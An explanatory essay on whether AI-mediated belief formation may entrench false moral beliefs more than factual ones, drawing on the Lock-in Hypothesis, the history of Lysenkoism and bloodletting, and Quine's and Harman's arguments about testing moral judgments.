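# Why false moral beliefs may be harder to correct than false factual beliefs when AI mediates belief

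## What is the claimed asymmetry?

The claim is that when people rely on AI for answers, false moral beliefs are more likely to persist than false factual ones. People discover that many of their beliefs are wrong by acting on them, as when a remedy fails or a crop comes up thin. Philosophers have long disputed whether moral beliefs face any similar check. The dispute now has practical importance because many people put their questions to AI systems, chiefly chatbots that run on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing). These systems may change how quickly a society corrects its mistakes, and some researchers fear that they will make certain mistakes permanent.

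Two invented societies show where the claim comes from.

In the first, every household buries a copper plate at each corner of its fields before sowing, because everyone believes that copper raises the yield of barley by a third. Copper does nothing for barley, so the harvest is smaller than people expected, and a household too poor to buy copper brings in as much grain as its neighbours. People can keep believing in copper by blaming the rain or saying that the poor household has better soil. But the granary holds less than expected every year, whatever anyone thinks about copper, and everyone would rather have more grain than less.

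In the second society, nearly everyone with influence believes that the suffering of one hereditary group matters less than other people's. Members of the group do the most dangerous work, and they go without medicine when it runs short. The harvests come in and the mines are profitable. Everyone accepts that the group suffers. Physicians know that its members feel pain as others do, and the members say so themselves.

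It is unclear how this second society would discover that it was wrong. A revolt in the mines would show that the arrangement was dangerous to keep up, but not that it was wrong, and from their standpoint the owners might reasonably conclude that they need more guards.

### The terms

A *factual belief* is a belief about how the world is, was or will be, such as that copper raises yields. An *evaluative belief* is a belief about what is good, right, just or worth wanting. Moral beliefs are the evaluative beliefs most relevant here, but beliefs about what makes a painting good or a life go well are also evaluative.

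A *reality test* is an event whose outcome does not depend on what people believe and which can show them that a belief is false. The harvest meets both conditions, because the villagers' beliefs don't affect how the barley grows, and a thin crop can count against the belief that copper works. A village vote on whether copper works fails the first condition, since the result only records what the villagers already think. A storm on a planet that no telescope can reach fails the second, because nobody can learn anything from it.

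*Corrective feedback* is broader and includes any process that pushes a mistaken belief toward revision, such as reality tests, protest, argument and lived experience. In the second society, a ruling family's child raised by a nurse from the despised group may, as an adult, no longer be able to believe that the nurse's pain matters less. The child's experience has put pressure on a belief without any prediction failing. So even a complete absence of reality tests would not by itself mean that there is no correction.

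A *consensus* is a belief held by nearly everyone in a society, or by everyone whose view counts in its decisions. The ranking of suffering would therefore still be a consensus even if every miner rejected it, because nobody consults the miners when making decisions.

*Entrenchment* means that a belief becomes harder to revise, whether or not it is true. It comes in degrees and is often welcome. In most countries, for example, the belief that slavery is wrong is deeply entrenched, and few people would want to weaken it. *Lock-in* is entrenchment so strong that revision is practically impossible for a very long time. Usage of the term varies, even within a single work. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) first uses it for a state in which a set of ideas stays dominant while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. The paper's mathematics uses a narrower definition, the irreversible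 entrenchment of a belief, and its conclusion applies the term only to beliefs that are confident and false. These differences affect what evidence can show. A researcher can measure a shrinking range of opinion over a year or so, but cannot establish in that time that the change is irreversible, because the range may widen again.

*AI mediation* means that people form beliefs through AI systems that answer, summarise, advise, draft or filter. For example, a farmer might ask a chatbot whether copper works. A less obvious case is someone who asks it to help write a letter refusing a relative a loan. The request is for wording, but the help may also convey a view about what relatives owe each other.

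Many ordinary sentences express both a factual belief and an evaluative one. "This policy is cruel" says that the policy causes suffering and that the people responsible know this or do not care, and it also condemns the policy. Somebody could accept the description but think the suffering was deserved, and would then probably not call the policy cruel. Philosophers call such words "thick", and some of them doubt that the description can be fully separated from the condemnation. A rough separation is enough here. Evidence about what the policy does to people bears directly on the description, but it bears on the condemnation only through a further belief about what people may do to one another.

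"Failure" is partly an evaluative word in the farming case too, since the harvest counts against copper because everyone in that society wants a fuller granary. But the case is easy because the belief being tested (copper works) is independent of the standard of failure (too little grain). A person can be wrong about copper and still recognise that an empty granary is bad. In the second society, the belief being tested is about whose suffering counts, and that same belief determines whether people see a miner's suffering as a sign that something has gone wrong. Most of the asymmetry, if there is one, comes from this dependence.

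### The argument in four claims

The argument runs as follows.

1. A false factual consensus tends to cause failures that its holders can notice.
2. A false moral consensus need not cause such failures.
3. AI mediation can make a consensus more uniform and more lasting.
4. So values are easier to entrench than facts.

Each step needs more than it states.

The claim about factual error assumes, first, that people act on the belief. A society can be wrong about the age of the stars indefinitely if nothing it builds or plants depends on the answer. Second, the failure must come soon enough, and stand out enough from ordinary bad luck, for someone to connect it with its cause. A mistake about growing barley, with one harvest a year and a neighbour's field for comparison, is easier to trace than a diet that shortens life by two years, forty years on. Third, whoever makes the connection must be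 able to say so and get a hearing, which Soviet agronomists often could not under Lysenkoism, the state-backed doctrine of crop breeding named after Trofim Lysenko. The word "tends" allows for exceptions, but the claim is still about what usually happens, so we can settle it only by looking at the record.

The claim about moral error is worded much more weakly. "Need not" is true if even one false moral consensus could persist without a failure that its holders would notice, and the society with the mines seems to be an example. But a single possible case is not enough to support a conclusion about values in general. That conclusion requires false moral consensuses to escape noticeable failure more often than false factual ones do, and the last line of the argument depends on this stronger reading.

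The stronger reading depends in turn on how moral beliefs relate to factual ones. People who rank some human beings below others usually give reasons, many of them factual, such as that the lower group feels less pain or could not govern itself. People can test these claims against reality. The argument therefore works only if people keep the ranking after its factual reasons fail, or find new reasons as fast as the old ones fail. The society with the mines has no factual reasons for its ranking, which makes it a clear but unusual example.

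Qiu and colleagues draw a contrast close to the one between copper and the mines, but they use the word "false" for only one side of it. They write that a population may converge on false beliefs where objective truth is possible, and their example is geocentrism, the belief that the sun and the planets circle the earth. In domains without objective truth, it may converge on harmful beliefs, and their examples are slavery and racism. They therefore assume that there is no objective truth about whether slavery is wrong. They do not argue for this assumption, and may not need to for their purposes, but many philosophers reject it, and whether moral beliefs can be true or false at all is one of the oldest disputes in ethics.

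The basis for the second claim depends on whether there are moral truths. If there are none, no event could show a moral belief to be false, so reality tests for morals are logically impossible. If there are moral truths, the tests may be missing only because such truths are hard to discover, and it is reasonable to ask whether some kind of experience can reveal them. Replacing "false" with "harmful" does not avoid the difficulty. The mine owners are wrong about whether a harm counts and how much, so a society that uses their standards to look for harm will report very little of it.

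Geocentrism complicates the claimed asymmetry because it was a false factual belief that lasted for well over a thousand years. Astronomers who held it could still predict eclipses and the positions of the planets well enough for most purposes, and the error caused no crops to fail. A factual error can be as hard to notice as a moral one when it has few practical consequences. The more important distinction may therefore be between beliefs that get tested and beliefs that don't, with facts and values spread unevenly across the two groups.

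### What AI mediation has to do

The claim about AI depends on a feedback loop, which Qiu and colleagues describe and also express as a mathematical model. Developers train a language model on what people have written and on which answers people prefer. The model's answers then influence what its users write and prefer, which becomes training material for the next version. Suppose that a thousand people lean slightly toward some view. The model learns this lean and repeats it in its answers. Each user takes the model for an independent adviser, so they treat its answer as a second opinion and lean a little further. The next version is then trained on the stronger lean. Everyone has grown more confident although nobody has observed anything new, because people have counted their own earlier opinions again as fresh evidence.

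For this to make a consensus more *uniform*, many people must use a small number of systems, the systems' answers must lean the same way for most users, and users must adopt at least some of the views in those answers. Qiu and colleagues contrast language models with the recommender systems that choose posts and videos on social media. Recommender systems tailor their output to each person, which is why critics have blamed them for driving groups apart. Developers mostly tune language models to the combined preferences of users, which pulls users toward one shared view. In their account, tailoring a chatbot to each user would not obviously help, because it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

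The condition about many people and few systems looks easy to meet. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. Engadget's live blog of the event, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), reports that chief executive Sam Altman said 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week. That is roughly one person in seven using a single company's product, by that company's own count. But the figure measures use, and belief only indirectly, since it counts someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula the same as someone who asks whether to forgive a brother.

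For a consensus to last, people must also find it hard to absorb evidence against it, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in discussing the limits of their work. A confident population that still changes its mind when the crop fails is not locked in. They name forces that work against lock-in, including people's own fact-checking and abilities that language models acquire independently of human opinion, but leave open how strong these forces are relative to the feedback loop. It is easier to picture both forces correcting a false belief about barley than one about whose suffering counts, which is one reason to suspect that AI mediation might affect factual and moral beliefs differently.

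The suspicion is needed because the third claim, as stated, does not distinguish facts from values. If AI mediation entrenched every consensus equally, values would be easier to entrench than facts only if they already were, and AI would raise the stakes of an existing difference without widening it. In a bolder version of the argument, AI widens the difference by leaving reality tests for factual beliefs mostly in place while weakening whatever else corrects moral ones. Historical evidence could do much to settle the first, more modest version. Testing the bolder one requires evidence about how developers train these systems and how the systems affect their users.

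Both versions of the claim require a fair comparison between moral and factual beliefs. Comparing a factual belief that every harvest tests with a moral belief that nothing tests can easily make the moral one seem harder to correct. Comparing a belief about the remote past with a rule about whose turn it is to wash up would probably give the opposite result. Both versions also assume that protest, argument and lived experience do not fully make up for the missing reality tests. Finally, they assume that a belief stays the same if nothing tests it. This does not follow, since taste in children's names is not tested against reality either, yet it changes with every generation.

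## Do failures in practice correct false factual beliefs?

In farming, it seems obvious that failures in practice correct false factual beliefs, so a false farming doctrine that kept official support for about thirty years is a good test of that claim. The doctrine came from Trofim Lysenko, a Ukrainian peasant's son who trained as an agronomist and, from the late 1920s, promised Soviet leaders quicker results than geneticists could offer. The order of events gives only limited support to the account, often repeated, that failed harvests eventually exposed him.

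### What farms tried and what they harvested

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn because it needs a cold spell before it will flower, but a harsh winter can kill the seedlings. Lysenko proposed moistening and chilling the seed, then sowing it in spring, a treatment called vernalization. Researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied the effect and had seen no increase in yields (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). Lysenko also denied that genes exist and held that plants pass on changes they acquire during their lives, so that breeders could "retrain" a crop into a new variety in two or three years, while geneticists were asking for four or five. He later denied that plants of the same species compete with one another.

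In November 1929 four leading specialists called vernalization promising and advised thorough testing before farms adopted it widely. In 1931 the authorities ordered its immediate introduction. By 1935 more than 40,000 farms were sowing chilled seed on 2.1 million hectares, and Lysenko put the area for 1937 at 8.9 million.

The treatment barely raised yields. Huxley's *Revelations in Science*, an article in a popular magazine, reports that the plant breeder Petr Konstantinov analysed a large body of yield data in 1935 and found a gain of about four kilograms per hectare. Ordinary wheat fields yielded 700 or 800 kilograms per hectare in the 1940s, so the gain was roughly half of one per cent. Preparing the grain also took labour, and the treatment required twice as much seed to make up for damaged kernels and raised the risk of covered smut, a fungal disease. Lysenko claimed a gain of 15 per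 cent, according to Memorial University's *Science & Politics in the Soviet Union*, a teaching page, but he ran no controlled experiments that could have supported this.

No single farm could have noticed a difference of half a per cent, because the weather changes a harvest by far more than that. Konstantinov could estimate it because he pooled results from many fields. Lysenko's supporters gathered data by sending questionnaires to farms, whose managers had good reason to report what the ministry hoped to hear. They published the results mainly in a journal that Lysenko edited and in newspapers. An AI system that summarises field reports for officials could filter out failures in much the same way.

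Some failures were too large to miss. Lysenko also recommended sowing winter grain in Siberia into the unploughed stubble of the previous crop. In February 1948 the plant breeder Nikolai Tsitsin wrote to Stalin with the results. On the state farms of one Omsk trust in 1944, fields that had lain fallow yielded 1,110 kilograms per hectare and stubble fields yielded 510. In 1945 one of the region's best farms sowed 91 hectares of wheat by Lysenko's rules and harvested several huge stacks of weeds and about 600 kilograms of wheat from the whole area.

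So Stalin had a comparison with numbers in it. Six months later he approved a meeting that made Lysenko's biology compulsory.

### Why he rose while his methods failed

Borinskaya and colleagues write that by 1935 vernalization had proved unrealistically laborious or even harmful. Lysenko blamed enemies, which appealed to Stalin, who was then beginning his policy of terror. Lysenko also kept making new promises, so when one method failed, officials were already waiting for the results of the next.

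The famine of 1932–33 killed about six million people. Its main causes were forced collectivisation, drought and the state's seizure of grain, so it was poor evidence about vernalization either way, but it helped Lysenko by making officials desperate for a quick remedy. The commissar for agriculture asked Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist and president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, to give Lysenko every assistance. The government removed Vavilov from the presidency in 1935, and Lysenko took the post in 1938. In the purges of 1936–38 the state shot 12 of the academy's 52 academicians on false charges. Police arrested Vavilov in 1940, after Lysenko and his ally Isai Prezent had complained about him to the prime minister, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

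After the war, another famine killed about two million people. Lysenko then promised Stalin a branching wheat that would produce 15,000 kilograms per hectare, about twenty times the usual yield. He knew that earlier attempts to grow it commercially had failed.

The academy's session of 31 July to 7 August 1948 settled the matter politically. Of 56 speakers, eight defended genetics. One of them, the botanist Petr Zhukovskii, promised to accept Lysenko's method if it proved effective in practice. In his closing statement, Lysenko said that the party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Three of the eight recanted immediately and four did so later; only the geneticist Joseph Rapoport refused. That autumn, universities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost posts or rank.

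Good harvests achieved through genetics did not count against Lysenko's doctrine either. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetic methods to breed a productive, rust-resistant wheat, but at the session he credited Lysenko's school. Leading breeders continued to rely on Vavilov's work while pretending to follow Lysenko. This protected some harvests from the false theory, but it also meant that the theory got credit for what genetics had achieved.

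### What ended his power

Lysenko's failed methods weakened his position for a time. Officials reported his failures to Stalin, the party expelled Prezent in 1951, and in 1952 Stalin let a botanical journal print criticism of Lysenko's views on species. Borinskaya and colleagues see these as signs of an approaching fall. But after Stalin died in March 1953, Lysenko promised larger harvests to Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, and won his protection.

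A protest by scientists achieved more. On 11 October 1955, a large group of them sent the party leadership a 21-page memorandum demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance in biology. It was the main document in what is now called the Letter of Three Hundred. The signatories included physicists and heads of the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could not easily dismiss as it had dismissed biologists. Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous, but Lysenko gave up the presidency in 1956. He remained Khrushchev's personal adviser on farming and was president again from 1961 to 1962.

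Comparison with foreign science had mixed effects. During Stalin's last years it probably harmed the geneticists, because the Cold War made agreement with Western colleagues look disloyal. After the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953, even people outside biology could see that Lysenko's ideas were absurd, and scientists worried about the country's reputation and defence. Khrushchev kept Lysenko despite the evidence from American crops, which might have been expected to matter more to a politician. He admired American maize and bought the hybrid seed, which came from crossing inbred lines. This method had greatly increased American farmers' yields, but Lysenko rejected inbreeding.

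Khrushchev's removal by party colleagues in October 1964 was decisive, because until then Lysenko's political protection had kept critics from examining the records of the experimental farm he had run for years. In 1965 Lysenko lost the directorship of the Institute of Genetics. An expert commission examined the farm's records, and a devastating critique followed within months. His followers still led the agricultural academy, and the man who had chaired the 1948 session was its president from 1965 to 1978.

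Bad harvests may have contributed indirectly to the correction by weakening Khrushchev. The crop of 1963 was so poor that the Soviet Union bought grain abroad, and farming was among the grievances against him. But a bad harvest would have damaged him in the same way if Lysenko, his favourite agronomist, had been right. At most, the harvest made it easier to adopt a correction that scientists had been demanding for other reasons, which is a much smaller role than the common story claims.

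Historians differ over why the state protected Lysenko for so long. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist who began his history while Lysenko was still in power, emphasised political repression. *The consequences of political dictatorship for Russian science* (Soyfer, 2001) also emphasises dictatorship. David Joravsky gave more weight to the crisis in farming and to officials who wanted fast results. Loren Graham argued that Marxist philosophy did not require Lysenko's biology. Nikolai Krementsov argued that the Cold War turned the geneticists' foreign contacts from an advantage into a danger just as the geneticists were gaining ground. Borinskaya and colleagues reject the widespread belief that the geneticists almost won, arguing that Stalin needed both a promise of more grain and someone to blame for hunger. Robert Young, a historian of science on the left, complained that Medvedev, Joravsky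 and Graham all draw the same self-congratulatory lesson that science and politics should be kept apart.

Nils Roll-Hansen's account is the most relevant to the claimed asymmetry. It concentrates on the "practice criterion", the official Soviet view that practice is the test of a theory's truth. The Soviet state endorsed something very like the first claim. Yet its officials supported Lysenko even as the evidence of practical benefit became ever flimsier, as Turney puts it in *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of Roll-Hansen's book. They wanted grain quickly, but a fair comparison of methods takes several seasons. Without one, they judged theories by promised yields and whatever farms chose to report.

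Lysenko's biology also dominated in China from 1949 until a symposium in 1956, where geneticists could argue openly again. One of them, Tan Jiazhen, said that they dared to criticise Lysenko because the Soviet Union had started to. Yet during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid collectivisation and industrialisation that began in 1958, the government told peasants to plant seeds very close together. This makes sense only if plants of the same species do not compete, but they do, and the crowded seedlings deprived one another of light and water. Local officials reported record crops anyway, and the state took grain based on these reports. The grain seizures and the diversion of farm workers to steelmaking were among the larger causes of the famine that followed, and it is uncertain how many deaths the planting methods added.

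### Two thousand years of bloodletting

Dictatorship explains much of the survival of Lysenko's ideas, but other false factual beliefs have lasted far longer without it. European physicians bled patients from the time of the Hippocratic writings, in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, until well into the nineteenth century AD. Galen, the most influential physician of the Roman Empire, justified the practice with a detailed theory that many illnesses came from an excess or imbalance of bodily fluids. Bleeding does help in a few conditions, such as disorders in which the body stores too much iron. But it mostly weakened people with fevers and pneumonia, which were among the illnesses it was most commonly used to treat.

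In every generation, patients died after being bled, usually within days. These deaths did not refute the practice because physicians could not tell what would have happened without it. Many patients recover from a fever regardless of treatment, so each recovery looked like a cure. Physicians often bled the sickest patients most, so a death seemed to confirm that the illness had been serious or that treatment had started too late. Bleeding also immediately made flushed, restless patients pale and quiet, which looked like improvement.

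Powerful people were exposed to the error too. George Washington's attendants bled him four times on the last day of his life, in December 1799. That same month, a Philadelphia jury awarded $5,000 in libel damages to Benjamin Rush, the most famous American advocate of heavy bleeding. Rush had sued the journalist William Cobbett, who had used the city's death records to argue that bleeding yellow fever patients, as Rush did in 1793, killed people.

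Counting outcomes let physicians make comparisons that they could not make from memory. In Paris, Pierre Louis tabulated 77 pneumonia patients and published his full account in 1835. Physicians had bled all of them, so he compared those bled in the first four days of illness with those bled later. Those bled early were ill for about three days less on average, but 18 of the 41 died, compared with 9 of the 36 bled later. Louis concluded that bleeding had much less influence than physicians believed, but he continued to recommend it in severe cases. In Vienna in 1849, Joseph Dietl reported on 380 pneumonia patients. About one in five of the bled patients died, compared with about one in fourteen of those who received only a suitable diet. Neither man assigned treatments at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

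Even so, bloodletting declined slowly, and some physicians gave it up without admitting an error. In Edinburgh in the 1850s, William Alison argued that bleeding had once been right but that diseases had since changed. William Osler's standard textbook of 1892 still recommended bleeding for some cases of pneumonia. Counting patients' outcomes was one of several influences on the decline, and another was new knowledge of what disease does to tissue.

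### When consequences correct a belief

The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate and plentiful enough for people to learn the right lesson from experience, whereas in a wicked one it is missing, late or misleading, and experience can make people more confident in a mistake. One of his examples is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He felt his patients' tongues without washing his hands between examinations, and the patients developed typhoid because he had infected them.

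Hogarth and two colleagues later described the problem as a mismatch between the situation in which people learn and the one in which they use what they have learned. In the case of bloodletting, a physician who bled every seriously ill patient learned how bled patients fared, then used this to judge whether bleeding was better than leaving patients alone, though he had seen no comparable patients who were not bled.

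Hogarth's distinction concerns what one person can learn from experience. Konstantinov learned the right lesson in 1935, but farms continued to chill their seed, so correcting a whole society also depends on who suffers from the error and who can speak about it. The failure must come soon, and people must be able to trace it to the belief and report it. The two histories add a fourth condition, that the failure must hurt people with power.

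| Condition | Lysenko's methods | Bloodletting |
|---|---|---|
| The failure comes soon | Yes, usually within a season | Yes, often within days, but after apparent relief |
| People can trace it to the belief | Only by comparing fields, as Konstantinov did | Hardly at all before physicians compared groups of patients |
| It hurts people with power | Very little, since leaders could blame saboteurs | Yes, since the powerful were patients too |
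| People can report it safely | Rarely between the mid-1930s and 1964 | Usually, at some risk to money and reputation |

In both cases, failures came quickly but did not correct the false belief. Bloodletting harmed even the powerful, but nobody could connect a president's death with the treatment. Failures could be traced under Stalin, who had Tsitsin's figures but did not act on them.

The history of Soviet physics suggests that whether an error is corrected depends heavily on whether it would hurt people in power. After 1948, party ideologists planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. A failed bomb would have endangered the leadership in a way that a failed wheat crop did not. Because the same government left physics alone and crushed genetics, ideology alone cannot explain what happened to biology. *Lysenkoism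 in Biology*, an essay on the history site Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, likewise warns that the Lysenko affair was less typical of relations between science and ideology than people often assume.

When all four conditions hold, correction can be quick. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in October 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused limb defects unusual enough that physicians noticed the cluster. The harm appeared within months of the mothers taking the drug, and case histories pointed to a single cause. The affected families were ones governments could not ignore, and the physicians who raised the alarm did not risk prison. The company withdrew the drug in November 1961, about four years after launch. If thalidomide had instead slightly increased the risk of a common illness, it might have stayed on sale for decades.

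Bloodletting and Lysenko's biology are famous because they lasted, so we cannot use them to estimate how often practice corrects a factual mistake. Farmers and builders must have abandoned many bad ideas within a year or two and left no record of them. The claim that a false factual consensus "tends" to produce noticeable failure could therefore still be true of the beliefs people act on every day. But the two cases do show that failure in practice does not reliably correct a false belief unless somebody compares outcomes and can publish the result.

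### Factual beliefs that meet almost no test

Like geocentrism, some other factual errors have almost no practical consequences that could expose them. In 1897 the physicist Lord Kelvin estimated that the earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. The true figure is about 4.5 billion, more than a hundred times his highest estimate. Geologists objected that their rocks needed more time to form, and in the twentieth century physicists learned to date rocks by radioactive decay. Scientists had to look for a way to test the estimate because everyday life didn't provide one.

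There may be no evidence left to correct some false beliefs about the past. The people who painted the caves at Lascaux, in France, roughly 20,000 years ago presumably had a language, and it either had a word for "blue" or did not. They left no writing, so if everyone came to believe wrongly that it had such a word, later events would be unlikely to reveal the mistake. Many claims about the distant future are similarly hard for anyone alive today to check.

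An error can also have serious consequences that never reach the people who make it. Whether a lobster feels pain when a cook boils it alive is usually considered a factual question. If the cook wrongly believes that it feels no pain, the meal turns out just as well, and the lobster, the only one harmed, cannot report the mistake.

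## Can a moral belief be tested?

Suppose biologists proved that lobsters feel pain, and every cook accepted the proof. Cooks could still disagree about whether the pain matters enough to give up the dish, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle the disagreement. In the late 1970s, the American philosophers Willard Van Orman Quine and Gilbert Harman based arguments about morality as a whole on this difficulty. Each compared moral judgments with scientific observations and concluded that the moral judgments lacked something the observations had.

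### Quine on acts and predictions

Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, regretted the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". Alican (2021), in *Quine on Ethics*, splits the central passage into four claims, which together make this argument:

1. A scientific theory makes contact with the world through the events it predicts, and a moral code does so through the acts that people observe.
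2. Whether a predicted event happens does not depend on the theory. But "we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves".
3. So a successful prediction is some evidence that a theory corresponds to the world, whereas a moral judgment can at best cohere with our other moral judgments.
4. Ethics therefore has no claim to objectivity comparable with that of science.

Roger Gibson, a philosopher who defended Quine, illustrated the contrast between factual and moral disagreement with two scientists who disagree about whether a container holds acid. They put in litmus paper, it turns red, and the dispute is over. Two people who disagree about whether an act was wrong may be unsure what kind of act it was, or they may disagree about which kinds are wrong. Machado, in *Quine, Flanagan e a base metodológica da ética*, retells the example and says that they can't appeal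 to the independent course of nature in either case. This seems too strong for the first case, since a recording may settle whether a man lied if both people agree that lying is wrong. But if they disagree about whether lying is wrong, they have no comparable test.

Quine thought that ethics has only coherence to rely on. Dorsey (2006) argues in *A Coherence Theory of Truth in Ethics* that moral inquiry would still make sense on those terms. But coherence gives little protection against a false consensus. The mine owners' belief that miners' suffering matters less coheres very well with their laws, manners and way of sharing out medicine.

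Owen Flanagan, who shared Quine's wish to study ethics in the spirit of natural science, made two objections in 1982. One relied on Quine's own argument that a scientific hypothesis can't be tested on its own, because every prediction also depends on other beliefs, such as beliefs about the instruments. Flanagan concluded that scientists, too, judge by the standards of their own system, so ethics is no worse off than science. Gibson replied in 1988 that this exaggerates Quine's view. Quine had warned against overstating it, and he held that simple observation reports have empirical content of their own. The scientists may rely on many other beliefs, but they still have to accommodate the colour of the paper.

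Flanagan also proposed that practice does for ethics what observation does for science. People can try out a view of how to live, and the consequences may count against it. Olowoniyi, in *W.V.O. Quine on Ethics and Correspondence Theory of Truth*, objects that practices come from moral rules, as the practice of respecting elders comes from the rule that one should. The rule therefore justifies the practice, not the other way round. But experiments also come from theories, and their results can still surprise the theorist. Suppose parents beat their children for lying because they believe good parents do so, and the children become more skilful liars. The parents did not want this, and it gives them a reason to change their minds.

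Gibson's better answer was that the beatings turned out to be a poor means to honesty, and that Quine had already allowed that science can help with such moral questions by showing whether one valued thing leads to another. But justifying one aim by another has to stop at some ultimate aims that nothing further justifies. Alican makes the related point that people can observe what an act leads to, but need moral values, which they do not observe, to sort the results into good and bad.

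The mine owners want cheap ore and no trouble. Their practice gives them both, so by their own standards it works. It would fail Flanagan's test only if the miners made trouble, which Peter Railton thought people tend to do when a society neglects their interests. Putting a norm into practice therefore tests only whether it serves the aims of the people who judge the results.

Oyedola and Oyedola (2012), in *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics*, accept that Gibson refuted Flanagan but deny that this establishes Quine's thesis, since another critic might succeed where Flanagan failed. They also think it is a mistake to compare ethics with science, because the two have different goals and so need different methods. That may be a fair defence of ethics as a subject, but it does not help a society with a false moral consensus find out that it is wrong.

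### Harman on what explains a judgment

Harman's argument, in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), concerns the causes of observations. A physicist is watching a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails of vapour. She sees a trail and thinks, "There goes a proton." Elsewhere, a passer-by turns a corner, sees some youths set fire to a cat, and thinks that what they are doing is wrong. Both judgments are immediate, and both depend on what the observer has learned, since someone who knew no physics would see only a streak. The argument then runs:

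1. An observation supports a theory if the truth of the theory helps to explain why somebody made the observation.
2. A proton passing through the chamber helps to explain why the physicist made hers.
3. The passer-by's upbringing and psychology are enough to explain the judgment about the cat, whether or not it is really wrong to burn cats.
4. So the physicist's observation supports her theory, while the passer-by's judgment gives no comparable support to the belief that cruelty is wrong.

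Teaching notes from Pomona College include a letter that strengthens the third step. Around 1645, during the English Civil War, an officer in a besieged town wrote that his side had tied lighted matches to dogs, cats and worn-out horses and sent them towards the enemy, which he called recreation. Different upbringings seem to explain why this amused him but appals the passer-by.

But training shapes scientific observation too, as when physicians mistook the effects of bleeding for improvement. So the influence of upbringing on moral judgment isn't enough to support Harman's argument. He must also claim that the wrongness of the act adds nothing to the explanation of the judgment.

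Nicholas Sturgeon rejected that claim in the 1980s. He argued that if something is irrelevant to explaining an event, the event would have happened without it. So we should ask whether the passer-by would have judged the act wrong if it had not been wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, a course handout on Sturgeon's paper, distinguishes two ways of reading the question.

Sturgeon thought it most natural to imagine that the youths are doing nothing wrong because they are behaving differently, perhaps stroking the cat. The passer-by would not then have condemned them, so on this reading the wrongness of the act does help to explain the judgment. We could instead imagine that the youths burn the cat exactly as before, causing the same pain, and that this is somehow not wrong. The passer-by would still condemn it, so the wrongness no longer seems to help explain the judgment. Sturgeon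 answered that physics fails the same test. Even if the physicist's theory were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have seen the trail and thought of a proton.

Another of Sturgeon's examples shows where he and Harman disagree. Midshipman Woodworth was in charge of rescuing the Donner Party, travellers trapped in the Sierra Nevada mountains, and he failed them. One explanation is that he was "no damned good". According to Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), Harman would reply that Woodworth was vain, indecisive and indifferent to the people he was meant to help, and that these traits explain everything he did without any mention of badness. Sturgeon thought Woodworth's badness consisted of such traits, so an explanation that mentions them includes the badness.

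*Moral explanation* (Majors, 2007) surveys the limits of Sturgeon's test, along with other replies to Harman. One limit is that a thing can pass the test merely by accompanying the real cause. If a car's engine had been silent, the car would not have been moving, but the noise does not turn the wheels. Wrongness might accompany cruelty in the same way, while only the cruelty has any effect.

I think Sturgeon shows that Harman has not found a difference in principle between the two observations. But in practice, a physicist who doubts her reading of a vapour trail can use another kind of detector, built on different assumptions, and see whether the results agree. A passer-by who doubts her judgment about the cat can ask other people, but most of them had a similar upbringing.

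The test also gives different results for different judges. The handout mentions someone who hates children and would think they were up to no good whatever they did, so the wrongness of their acts plays no part in explaining his judgments. The mine owners resemble him, since they would approve of their way of rationing medicine whether the miners suffered a little or a great deal. Even if moral facts explain some people's moral judgments, a consensus can consist of judgments that those facts do not explain.

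### Testing the facts behind a moral view

A moral belief that cannot be tested directly may still depend on beliefs that can. Scientists test hypotheses together with other assumptions. A chemist who expects litmus paper to turn red is assuming that the liquid is acid, that the paper is fresh and that the label on the packet is correct. If the paper stays blue, she knows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Many moral conclusions also depend on several assumptions at once. For example, colonial governments often reasoned that people who cannot govern themselves need others to govern them, that the people of some colony could not govern themselves, and that they therefore needed a colonial government. The second claim is factual, and evidence can refute it.

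Religious moralities also often have factual premises. Anderson (2004) points out in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that their authority usually depends on claims about creation or revelation, which is why Christian fundamentalists attack the theory of evolution.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan uses the term "social moral epistemology" for the study of which institutions help or hinder people in acquiring the true beliefs they need to act well. He grew up in the segregated American South, where parents, ministers and teachers passed on false claims about black people to children who had good reason to trust them. He argues that good character gives little protection against such falsehoods, because a conscientious person who relies on these authorities can do great wrong while applying ordinary moral principles. On this account, much apparent moral error is factual error, and the remedies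 are those that help people get facts right, such as a free press and experts appointed on merit.

If Buchanan is right, the asymmetry between moral and factual beliefs is smaller than it looks. But false beliefs about a despised group may be as hard to correct as Lysenko's biology was, since the harm falls on people without power. Such beliefs can also produce their own evidence. A society that thinks a group incapable of learning may close its schools to them, and will then observe that few of them can read. This observation doesn't test the belief, because excluding people from school would lower their literacy whatever their ability.

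Some of these beliefs outlast the institutions they once supported. In a 2016 study of 222 white American medical students and trainee doctors, Kelly Hoffman and colleagues found that about half considered one or more false claims about black people's bodies at least possibly true. One such claim was that black people have thicker skin. Those who accepted more of these claims rated a black patient's pain as lower than a white patient's.

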